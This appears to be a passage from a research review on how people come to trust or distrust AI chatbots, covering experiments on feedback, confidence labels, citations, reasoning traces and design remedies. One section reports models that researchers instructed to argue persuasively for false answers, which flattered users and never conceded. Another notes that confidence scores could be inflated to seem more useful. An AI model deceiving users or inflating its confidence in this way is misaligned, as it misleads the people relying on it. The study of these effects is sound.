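People who got feedback followed an AI adviser much more often if it had been right before, but its record made no detectable difference to people who got none. The third experiment is the best test of feedback, because the researchers randomly assigned its 420 participants to get feedback or not. Without feedback, the rates of following advice in that experiment were 48% for the adviser that was always wrong and 38% for the other, a gap that could easily be chance.

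People can respond to an adviser's record and still rely on the adviser inappropriately. In the third experiment, the adviser's final answer was always wrong. The 67% who followed a previously helpful adviser had good reason to respect that record, but they gave up a correct answer, which participants had been 95% sure of on average.

Some of the 61% who followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times may have reasoned fairly well. Participants were answering the question they were least sure of, with an average confidence of only 21%. After four failures, the lawyer in the earlier example still thinks her chatbot is right 57% of the time, so if she had no idea how to answer a two-choice question, following it would seem better to her than guessing.

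People without feedback resisted many of the false answers. In the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet those who had disagreed with an adviser that was always wrong were no warier of it on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If so, a user can catch a chatbot's individual errors and still trust it as much as before.

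People's ratings of the adviser reflected its accuracy slightly better than their behavior did. In the second experiment, they rated from 1 to 7 how often it had been wrong. The average rating was 3.0 for the adviser that was always right and 4.0 for the one that was always wrong, although people followed both about equally often.

Knowledge helped people resist false answers only when they were already confident. The researchers pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record could not have affected the result. Among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, AI advisers were hardly more persuasive when they argued for the truth than when they argued for a false answer. Among those who were 90% confident, arguing for the truth gave advisers an advantage of about 17 percentage points. But confidence was a poor guide to who was right, since answers held with at least 90% confidence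 were wrong 45% of the time.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. In their fourth experiment, people who disagreed with an AI adviser on the first question adopted its answer 83% of the time. On the last question, the figure was 90% for AI advisers that had always been right, which was not a significant rise. But trust had little room to grow, and the comparison was not quite fair because, by design, three quarters of the first answers in it were right, compared with only half of the last ones. A fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned, suggests a rise from 74% to 90%. A good record may therefore add some trust, but people evidently trust AI advisers before they have one.

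The fourth experiment also compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers. Across all five questions, participants ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. The gap probably reflects persuasiveness more than trust in machines. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had, although 94% of those with an AI guessed correctly. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans'. The human advisers were other participants, who had to argue against their own first answer about half the time.

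The experiments differ from ordinary use in several ways. The main result about feedback comes from the first three, which used psychology students at one American university. The fourth recruited adults online but had no group without feedback. The AI adviser in the first three was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told it to argue for whichever answer they assigned and allowed it to say false things. An ordinary chatbot that makes an honest mistake may be less persuasive, or may admit the mistake when a user objects. Participants earned nothing for being right and had only five short conversations, whereas real users may have hundreds.

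Still, the feedback in these experiments was much better than most users ever get. It was immediate, clearly about the adviser, and from a source people had no reason to doubt.

### Trust before there is any record

A new user has no record to go by, so their starting level of trust matters. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people readily take advice from an algorithm they know almost nothing about. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and then guessed again. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The average weight of advice (how far people moved towards the estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.45 when the estimate was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people.

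The result was similar when people predicted the chart position of songs (0.37 and 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result for attraction. On average, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

Logg's results seem to contradict algorithm aversion, but Dietvorst and colleagues found that aversion mainly in people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes, and Logg's participants had seen none. The two sets of experiments are consistent if people start out fairly willing to trust an algorithm and lose trust when they see it fail. People who don't see it fail would keep their initial trust.

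High initial trust can be reasonable. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was almost perfect, yet even participants who thought it came from an algorithm moved their estimates less than halfway towards it on average. In another experiment, professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Logg's "algorithm" gave only a number, so the experiments can't show how much people initially trust a chatbot that also gives arguments for its answer.

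Jones and colleagues tested something close to this in their third experiment, where some participants saw only a one-line hint from an "LLM Assistant" instead of a conversation. On the last question, 17% of them followed the hint, compared with 42% of participants who had talked to the adviser and followed its answer. Arguments therefore seem to increase reliance well beyond the effect of the "AI" label, and in this case every argument supported a false answer.

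### Confidence in wrong answers

Even without feedback, users might learn something if an answer's wording showed how likely it was to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with the confidence of people who had read those answers with the model's usual explanations.

Their measure was *expected calibration error*. It groups answers by how confident someone was in them, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a user is 90% confident in 50 answers, of which 70% are right, and 60% confident in another 50, of which 60% are right. The gaps are 20 points and 0, so the error is 10 points.

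The error was much larger for people than for the models. On multiple-choice questions, this was mostly because people were overconfident in the models' answers. The models thus had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations did not convey it. A user who could see that information would have some basis for specificity, meaning trusting some answers more than others before finding out which were wrong.

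A wrong answer can also make users set aside their own doubts. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, and the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

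One of the experiments, with 812 people, also measured confidence and paid only some groups for accuracy. Those participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| | No AI, unpaid | AI available, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI available, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
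| Average confidence, out of 100 | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so its answers must have replaced some correct ones as well as some cases where people would have admitted they didn't know. In the experiments that measured accuracy, unpaid participants were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% of the time with it.

Payment helped only partly. Paid participants asked for the AI's advice a little less often than unpaid ones (on 4.9 of the 6 questions instead of 5.4) and were right more often, but still only about half as often as paid participants without AI. Under the payment scheme, people with AI would have lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions and those without it about 8 cents, while declining every question would have lost them nothing. Larger payments might have changed more. In a later experiment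 where the AI's answer appeared automatically, the share of unpaid participants who declined to answer was again about 1%, compared with 35% without AI.

Participants' average confidence of 76 was close to the lawyer's starting estimate of 80%, and it might have been reasonable for a chatbot whose answers had usually been good. But only 10% of the answers in the experiment were right, because Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions on which the model failed, and participants got no feedback on its accuracy. The experiment shows that confidence can stay high in an area where a model is nearly always wrong, but not that people would be overconfident in the same model on questions it usually gets right.

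Marcoccia and colleagues relate their results to what Shaw and Nave (2026) call "cognitive surrender", in which people let an AI's output override their own judgement. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether an AI's advice was accurate. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, even after it had made errors, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the pattern. One would expect this if people did not recognise the errors. If they did recognise them, the pattern is more worrying, because it would mean that people learn little even from errors they notice.

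In Marcoccia's experiments, people who stood to lose a few cents overrode the AI somewhat more often. They could still use their own judgement when they had a reason to, so "surrender" may be too strong a word for their reliance on the AI.

### Learning in ordinary use

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25 about false output from ChatGPT. About two thirds of the users had noticed some, and 14% weren't sure. Asked how such errors affected their trust, 49% said it had not changed, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said significantly.

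Unchanged trust could be a failure to learn or a sensible response. Some people said they had been sceptical from the start, and someone who already expects one answer in five to be wrong should not be surprised by one. Each new error also counts for less after a long record. If the lawyer's estimate of 80% came from 100 answers instead of 10, four failures would lower it only to 77%.

Some people lost trust during the survey itself, when they saw an example of a false answer. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Another worried about the many texts they had asked ChatGPT to summarise. These people had presumably received false answers before and counted them as good ones, as the lawyer does when her estimate rises to 86%. Seeing one false answer made them doubt all their earlier answers, which they could no longer check.

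Users' accounts of their own checking are not very reliable either. In the same survey, 38% said they always verified ChatGPT's output, but some of them also said they relied on its summaries uncritically.

Using records of what users did within the chat, Biswas and Lin found that users' challenges and requests for support were concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned the chatbot in at least about 71% of exchanges, compared with 28.7% overall. These conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%). One likely reason is that faulty code often fails to run, which makes errors easier to notice than false statements in an essay.

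If catching one error made users warier, questioning one answer should make them more likely to question the next. Within a conversation, the estimated link ranged from slightly negative to about 8 percentage points, depending on the method. Across all conversations, users were about 25 points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the one before, but most of this difference is because some conversations involve more doubt throughout. Biswas and Lin could not see whether the answers were right, so a weak link may partly reflect problems that the chatbot fixed.

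The chatbots' answers also gave users little to check. Appeals to research, experts or reports, which give an impression of evidence, appeared in 31.9% of the answers, while only 1.33% contained a web address. The method for detecting these appeals was imprecise, but that alone can't explain such a large difference. The records may also have lost some sources.

People who most need advice may also be the least able to judge it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had 200 people plan four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment day. They could ask for advice written by GPT-4, and did so for 81% of the events. People asked more often when they had less confidence in their own planning and more confidence in AI. Those who lacked confidence in themselves also followed the advice more closely.

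The researchers had removed an important step from each piece of advice. To measure the effect of the advice itself, they ran a second experiment that randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or none on two of their four events. This time, the advice was missing three steps.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all the steps in a model plan that people included | 43.5% | 55.5% |
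| Share of the missing steps that people included | 24.7% | 17.9% |

The advice made plans more complete overall, but it also made people more likely to overlook what it left out. Colombatto and colleagues take this as a sign that people didn't check the advice thoroughly. Another possible explanation is that people who plan alone have to think through the whole event, while those given a long list think mostly about what is on it.

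Receiving the advice increased people's confidence in the AI. This was partly justified because their plans improved, but an omission gives people especially little feedback, since there is no false statement to notice. The advice also raised people's confidence in their own planning, but this effect was barely statistically significant and did not carry over to the next event, which they planned without help.

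Frequent users have more chances to learn, but a habit of relying on AI may make them less attentive. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one with 338 students and one with 563 online workers. Participants saw a hospital's instructions to a patient going home beside a version that GPT-4o had written. In some versions the researchers had changed medical details in several places. Participants then rated their trust in the AI and its output. They had also answered questions about how much they depended on generative AI, a reliance the researchers call "learned dependency".

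People trusted correct versions more than incorrect ones, but the difference was smaller among those who depended more on AI. In the larger experiment, a correct version raised trust by about 0.20 points on a five-point scale for someone of average dependency. This estimated increase shrank by 0.46 points for each extra point of dependency, so it disappeared less than half a point above the average.

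Unlike most users, these participants had the correct text on the screen. They could see the errors immediately, and the errors were clearly the AI's. If the result is right, good conditions for learning are not enough, because users also have to look for errors.

The researchers measured dependency with a questionnaire and did not create it, so they can't show that habit dulled anyone's judgement. People who read less carefully may instead come to depend on AI more. The trust questionnaire in the larger experiment included general statements such as "I trust AI tools", which someone who depends on AI may agree with regardless of what they have just read. In the student experiment, the questionnaires on trust and dependency overlapped too much to be clearly separate measures.

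### Uneven skill and changing models

A chatbot may be far better at one task than at another that looks just as easy, so a user's experience with one may be a poor guide to its reliability on the other. This variation is missing from the discussion so far, which treats reliability as a single figure for the user to learn.

Marcoccia and colleagues' questions about films are a good example. Someone could test a chatbot by asking for the plot of *Bend It Like Beckham*, which many websites describe, and get a perfect answer. They would then have some reason to trust it on the colour of the uniforms, but Step 3.5 Flash would probably get that wrong. A person who had seen the film would expect to be able to answer both questions, and might assume that a chatbot could too.

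Users also get the most feedback in subjects they know well, where they need the chatbot least. A historian notices its mistakes about her own period but not its mistakes about tax. Even if she judges its history accurately, that experience can mislead her about its tax advice. If it is better at history, perhaps because more has been written about her period, she will learn to trust it too much on tax. If it is worse at history, she may refuse good tax advice.

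The lawyer could keep a separate tally for each kind of task, as functional specificity requires, but she would learn more slowly. Forty answers with feedback are enough for a fairly good overall estimate. Divided evenly among ten kinds of task, they come to four each, and four correct answers would raise her estimate for one kind of task only from 80% to 86%. She would also have to guess where one kind of task ends and another begins.

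New models also make old experience less useful. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models often answered correctly, although all three misidentified the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Someone who had learned from Step 3.5 Flash never to ask a chatbot about such details would have been right about that model but mostly wrong about these three.

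An update can also change the clues that help users recognise errors. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 during Jones and colleagues' experiments, so they used GPT-5 for the last one. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for a false answer, it admitted the truth in 4.6% of conversations on the questions that both models discussed. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations. It also flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. A user who had learned that GPT-4.5 backs down when it is wrong might have taken GPT-5's persistence as a sign that it was right. The researchers had instructed both models to persuade, so the difference may be smaller in ordinary use.

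When models improve, a user who has learned from experience may trust them too little. Suppose the lawyer gets 40 more answers from her chatbot and learns that half are wrong. Her tally is now 28 right and 22 wrong, so she thinks the chatbot is right 56% of the time. The developer then replaces the model with one that is right 95% of the time.

| What she does after the update | Her estimate after 20 new answers | After 100 new answers |
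|---|---|---|
| Counts old and new answers equally | 67% | 82% |
| Drops the old record and starts again from 8 in 10 | 90% | 94% |
| Had already stopped using it | 56% | 56% |

If she counts every answer equally, she still trusts the new model too little after 100 answers. Starting the count again works much better here, but if the update hadn't improved the model at her kind of task, she would be discarding a good warning and going back to trusting it too much. She may also not know that there has been an update, or what it changed.

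None of these experiments replaced a model partway through to see how quickly people would adjust, and *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* lists the effect of software updates as a question for future research. Real users may do better than the lawyer because they can read about new models or hear about them from colleagues, or they may do worse if they remember one bad failure longer than dozens of routine successes.

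Underreliance of this kind is hard to correct through experience. Users who trust a chatbot too much keep using it and have more chances to notice its errors, while those who have given up on it no longer see how it performs. A developer who sensibly stopped using AI after METR's first trial would have had to try it again, despite that evidence, to find out that later tools probably did save time.

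## What brings reliance closer to reliability

A warning that frightened people into rejecting everything a chatbot wrote would end overreliance but also make the chatbot useless. Judging a remedy requires comparing how often people accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones.

Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and its developer tries two remedies.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
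|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 56 of 80 (70%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 points |
| A general warning about mistakes | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 10 points |
| A mark beside doubtful answers | 60 of 80 (75%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 45 points |

The warning stops the user from relying on four wrong answers, but also on 16 right ones. In signal detection terms, it changes their bias but barely changes their sensitivity. The mark, by contrast, makes them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

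A change in bias can still help people who accept far too much or far too little, but a warning that suits one model may do harm when the developer replaces that model with a better one.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score can help people tell right answers from wrong ones if it is higher for answers that are more likely to be right. Suppose a chatbot is right on 75 of 100 questions, and a user working alone would be right on 70% of any group of those questions.

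| Scores on the answers | What the user does | Questions she gets right |
|---|---|---|
| None | Follows every answer | 75 |
| 95% on half and 55% on the rest, both accurate | Follows the 95% answers and uses her own judgement on the rest | 82.5 |
| 95% on half and 55% on the rest, assigned at random | The same | 72.5 |
| 75% on every answer | Follows every answer | 75 |

She does worse with random scores than with no scores. A score of 75% on every answer is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help her, because it never varies. A useful score has to be roughly accurate and vary from answer to answer.

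In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested well-calibrated and miscalibrated confidence scores on 184 people who solved logic puzzles with an AI's recommendations. Accuracy rose by 20% with well-calibrated scores and by about 2% with miscalibrated ones. People tended to accept recommendations with high scores even when they were wrong, and miscalibrated low scores led them to reject some that were right. Participants also found the AI more useful when its confidence was high. A developer could therefore make a system seem more useful by raising all its confidence scores, although the scores would then be less accurate.

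Even good scores leave some errors that people can't detect. The user in the example still accepts two or three wrong answers among the 50 marked 95%. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores.

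People seem to take confidence labels more or less at face value. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American users of generative AI one chatbot conversation about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong, including one that gave a starting dose five times too high. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

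On a five-point scale, people rated answers labelled as high confidence as more accurate (3.77) than those labelled as low confidence (3.62). They also rated right answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The label therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and it affected ratings of right and wrong answers alike. It could not have improved people's judgement, because it contained no information about correctness. Participants only rated the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have acted on them.

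People also disagree about what "85% confident" means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, who variously took it to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer matched its source. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. If users read it that way, even an accurate score could lead to overreliance.

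### Doubt in words and colours

Chatbots can also express doubt in ordinary language, though developers can't assume models will do this at the right moments. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), language models systematically fail to convey how uncertain they are, which can lead people to rely on wrong output.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested expressions of uncertainty in AI answers to medical questions in an experiment with 404 people. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, participants agreed with them less often and answered more accurately themselves. The gain in accuracy seems to have come from less overreliance, although some overreliance remained. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. These results are encouraging, but they suggest that a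 warning's effect can depend on small changes in phrasing.

Coloured highlighting has been less effective. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans the answers Google's AI search gave to questions on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. For some participants, orange highlighting marked passages where the model had low certainty. For others, green highlighting also marked passages where it had high certainty.

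Highlighting lowered both trust and willingness to share the answer. Both fell more when people saw orange alone than when they saw orange and green together. Li and Aral conclude that showing a model's confidence lowers trust whether that confidence is high or low. Their design doesn't quite support this, because nobody saw green alone. The orange passages may have caused the fall, and the green ones may have partly offset it.

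People also spent less time on highlighted answers, which suggests that the colours didn't prompt careful checking. Li and Aral measured trust in the whole answer, so their result can't show whether people trusted the right passages more than the wrong ones. Warren and colleagues cite another study in which highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. This looks more like a general shift towards rejecting answers than an improvement in judgement.

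### Links to sources

A link to a source lets a user check an answer, but it may also make the answer look already checked. In Li and Aral's experiment, links raised trust just as much when they were broken, invalid or made up as when they were valid.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found something similar when 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the citations with random ones from other people's questions. Random citations raised trust, but by less than relevant ones did. Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it, so those who looked may have noticed that it had nothing to do with their question. But they checked citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had them.

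There is better evidence on whether sources improve decisions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult questions with two possible answers each, along with answers from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

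| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% |

People who saw only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers tended to sound more plausible. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, as a good remedy should. Explanations raised agreement with both. The increase was larger for right answers, but the difference could have been due to chance.

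Sources helped, but not mainly by getting people to read them. People clicked on a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never clicked at all. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. They also took about twice as long, and most of them still agreed with the wrong answer.

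The best combination depends on how accurate the model is, and one that works well with a poor model can be wrong for a good one. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 95% of the time, those who saw only sources would get 71% of questions right, and those who also saw an explanation would get 77%. Explanations would help because most mistakes would now come from rejecting right answers, which explanations make less likely. Both groups would still do much worse than someone who accepted every answer, who would get 95% right. In practice, though, people might learn to trust a model that good.

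Kim, Vaughan and colleagues also looked at explanations that contradicted themselves. One wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't.

In this case, contradictions were a good clue that an answer was wrong, because they appeared in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and none of those for right ones. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, the researchers made contradictory answers right as often as consistent ones. Software that pointed out contradictions could help, but it would have missed nine of Theta's 12 wrong answers. This clue would also become rarer if a model wrote more consistently without becoming more accurate.

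### Explanations and reasoning traces

Many current models generate a long text, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. Some developers show users the trace, and others show a summary. Researchers have found that the trace doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, even though it looks like a record of that process.

Palod and colleagues tested whether traces and other explanations help people judge answers they can't easily check. They gave school leavers difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

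| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| A summary of the reasoning trace | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| The full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures don't really support the second claim. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. Overall accuracy was 60% with either the full trace or the arguments for and against.

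The arguments on both sides look better when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, as with the dose of a medicine, while the trace may help more when most answers are right. But each group had only 25 people, so a seven-point difference, such as 54% versus 47%, could easily be due to chance.

People were poor judges of what helped them. They said 83% of the time that the argument for the answer helped them understand how the AI had reached it, compared with 57% for the full trace. But a different model had written that argument afterwards, so it could hardly describe how the first model had reached the answer.

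A larger experiment gave a less favourable result for traces. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten logic problems from a law school admission test with help from a model that answered five of them correctly.

| | Answer only | Summary of the trace | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
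| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Summaries raised trust without improving people's scores. On a 100-point scale, people were five to seven points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and neither kind of trace increased that difference.

The full trace seems to have done harm, but the group that saw it also used a different model, because the other groups' model doesn't reveal its full traces. The researchers chose problems on which both models did equally well, but the models may still have differed in how clearly they wrote or how they handled follow-up questions.

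The two studies' results may also differ because their participants weren't equally able to solve the problems themselves. People in the law school experiment often could, since they beat the model in every group. Most of the problems in the study by Palod and colleagues were too hard for the participants. Among those who said they couldn't solve a problem, 47% judged a bare answer correctly and 59% did so with a full trace. Among those who said they already knew the solution, 80% judged a bare answer correctly and 64% did so with a full trace. These groups are small, but the results fit the idea that a trace helps people who have no other way to judge an answer and distracts those who do.

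### Making people think, or making checking easier

People often ignore sources and explanations because using them takes effort. Designers can respond by requiring the effort or by reducing it.

*Cognitive forcing* means requiring people to stop and think before they decide. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where a checklist or an enforced pause can interrupt a hasty decision. For example, a doctor might have to name a second possible illness before settling on the first.

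*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that forcing people to think about an AI's recommendation reduced overreliance more than simply explaining the recommendation did. But people tended to dislike the versions of this approach that worked best, and found them frustrating or complex.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) looked instead at the effort of checking, and found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made an answer easier to check. On this view, people who ignore an explanation may have judged, perhaps correctly, that reading it would take more effort than it was worth.

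When answers are easier to check, checking becomes worthwhile at a lower chance of error. That threshold is the burden of a check divided by the burden of a missed error. If a missed error would waste two hours of a user's time and the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, a check is worthwhile when it takes less than six minutes.

| How the user checks | Time per check | Worth checking if the chance of error is above | Should she check? |
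|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the linked report | 10 minutes | 8.3% | No |
| Reads the relevant sentence beside the answer | 1 minute | 0.8% | Yes |

It now makes sense for the user to check every answer, even though neither the chatbot nor her trust in it has changed. This assumes that the sentence is enough to expose an error, which it may not be if the chatbot has taken it out of context.

The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred excerpts from a source to a bare link, because they could see which part supported the answer. One said she would click on a link but might not if she was in a rush, because checking was "extra work".

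Ease of checking also explains some of the results on explanations. Someone who looks at the numbers can spot a contradiction about Brazil's population in seconds. A long reasoning trace on a logic problem may take longer to check than the problem takes to solve, which would explain why it didn't help people who could solve the problem themselves.

Tests with language models have so far given mixed support for making people think first. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered logic questions or estimated quantities from images, then saw advice from a language model and answered again. Three changes to the advice were meant to improve reliance. According to Palod and colleagues, the changes reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance, so people apparently became more cautious without getting better at choosing when to be cautious.

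The full-trace condition in the law school experiment was also partly a forcing design. Participants had to read the trace and then press a button to reveal the model's answer. The researchers hoped this would lead participants to form their own answer, but they did worse than people who saw the model's answer at once. The trace or the change of model could explain this result, so it isn't good evidence against forcing. It does suggest that making people wait is not enough if what they read in the meantime steers them towards the model's answer.

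*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which questions designed to make people reason about a model's answer helped them spot flawed claims. Required checks may also reach people who would skip optional ones. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, the people who chose to check citations tended to be those who trusted the answers less. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a required check in the form of a button lowered trust in false answers. But required approval can lose its effect with repetition, as it did with users who approved a coding agent's commands.

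### Clarifying questions

Chatbots increasingly ask a question or two before they answer. If someone wants a new lock for their front door, the chatbot might ask whether they would rather fit it themselves or pay someone else to. These questions should lead to more suitable answers, but answering them may also make people think the chatbot has understood everything else they asked for.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with 180 people who made everyday choices, such as buying earbuds, renting a flat or planning a trip. Half of them answered two questions before they saw each recommendation. Some recommendations broke a requirement that was plainly stated on the screen. For example, one offered a lock that users could fit themselves, as the user preferred, but it would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it within one.

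| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People who answered clarifying questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, although their general trust in the assistant did not change. They accepted more correct recommendations, which was partly justified because the recommendations matched their preferences. But they also accepted more flawed ones, so the gap between the two acceptance rates grew only from 22 to 24 points. Clarifying questions seem to reduce underreliance and increase overreliance by similar amounts.

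The questions had a particularly strong effect on whether people accepted flaws in the subjects they covered. People accepted 60% of flawed recommendations when the assistant had asked about the subject of the flaw, and 43% when it had not. Someone who has just discussed how to fit a lock may feel that everything about the fitting is settled, including the date. A question about preferences could instead remind people of their fixed requirements, but Zheng and colleagues did not test a question designed to do this.

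Even participants who later said they had spotted the specific flaw had accepted the flawed paragraph 24% of the time. Some may have decided to tolerate the flaw, and others may have missed it but claimed otherwise once the researchers pointed it out.

### Teaching users

A short lesson on how AI works appears to do little to bring people's reliance on it closer to its reliability. Some participants in Li and Aral's experiment read Google's own account of how its AI search works, including its advantages and drawbacks. Reading this had no effect on trust on average, and it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI.

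This was a weak test of teaching, since the text also contained the assurance that high-quality web results reduce errors. A neutral lesson might work better, especially if it covered which tasks a model does badly. Practice with answers, followed by feedback on whether each was right, seems more promising still, because feedback helped people tell good advisers from bad ones in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Its value would depend on how similar the practice questions were to people's real ones, and on how soon the model changed.

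### Comparing the remedies

The table compares the remedies using the best evidence on each. The studies used different tasks, so it is a rough guide and not a ranking.

| Remedy | Overreliance | Underreliance | Users' satisfaction | Effort for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated confidence scores | Probably lower | Probably lower | Higher | Little |
| Miscalibrated confidence scores | Higher when confidence is too high | Higher when confidence is too low | Higher when confidence is high | Little |
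| "I'm not sure, but" | Lower | Unclear | Less confidence in the system | Little |
| Highlighting doubtful text | Lower in one study | Higher in the same study | Less trust | Little |
| Accurate links | Lower | Lower | Higher | More time, mainly for those who click |
| Explanation for the answer | Higher | Lower | Higher | Some reading |
| Arguments for and against | Possibly lower | Possibly lower | Fairly high | More reading |
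| Full reasoning trace | Mixed results | Mixed results | More trust, but often not found helpful | A lot of reading |
| Cognitive forcing | Lower | Unclear | Often lower | High |
| Clarifying questions | Higher | Lower | Higher | Two questions, then less reading |

Only well-calibrated confidence scores, accurate source links and perhaps arguments for and against an answer seem to reduce both overreliance and underreliance. Developers can't use scores or links to make up for a model that invents sources or gives no sign of when it is wrong, because the scores and links would then be unreliable too. Marcoccia and colleagues found that paying people for accuracy also helps somewhat, but ordinary users aren't paid for it.

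### Why products may leave out remedies that work

Users notice the inconvenience of a remedy for overreliance immediately, but they may never notice its benefit. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time, and its developer makes users think of a reason why each answer might be wrong before they can use it. If this step helps users catch two of the five errors in 100 answers, they will have gone through it 98 times without benefit. They may also credit their own judgment for the two catches.

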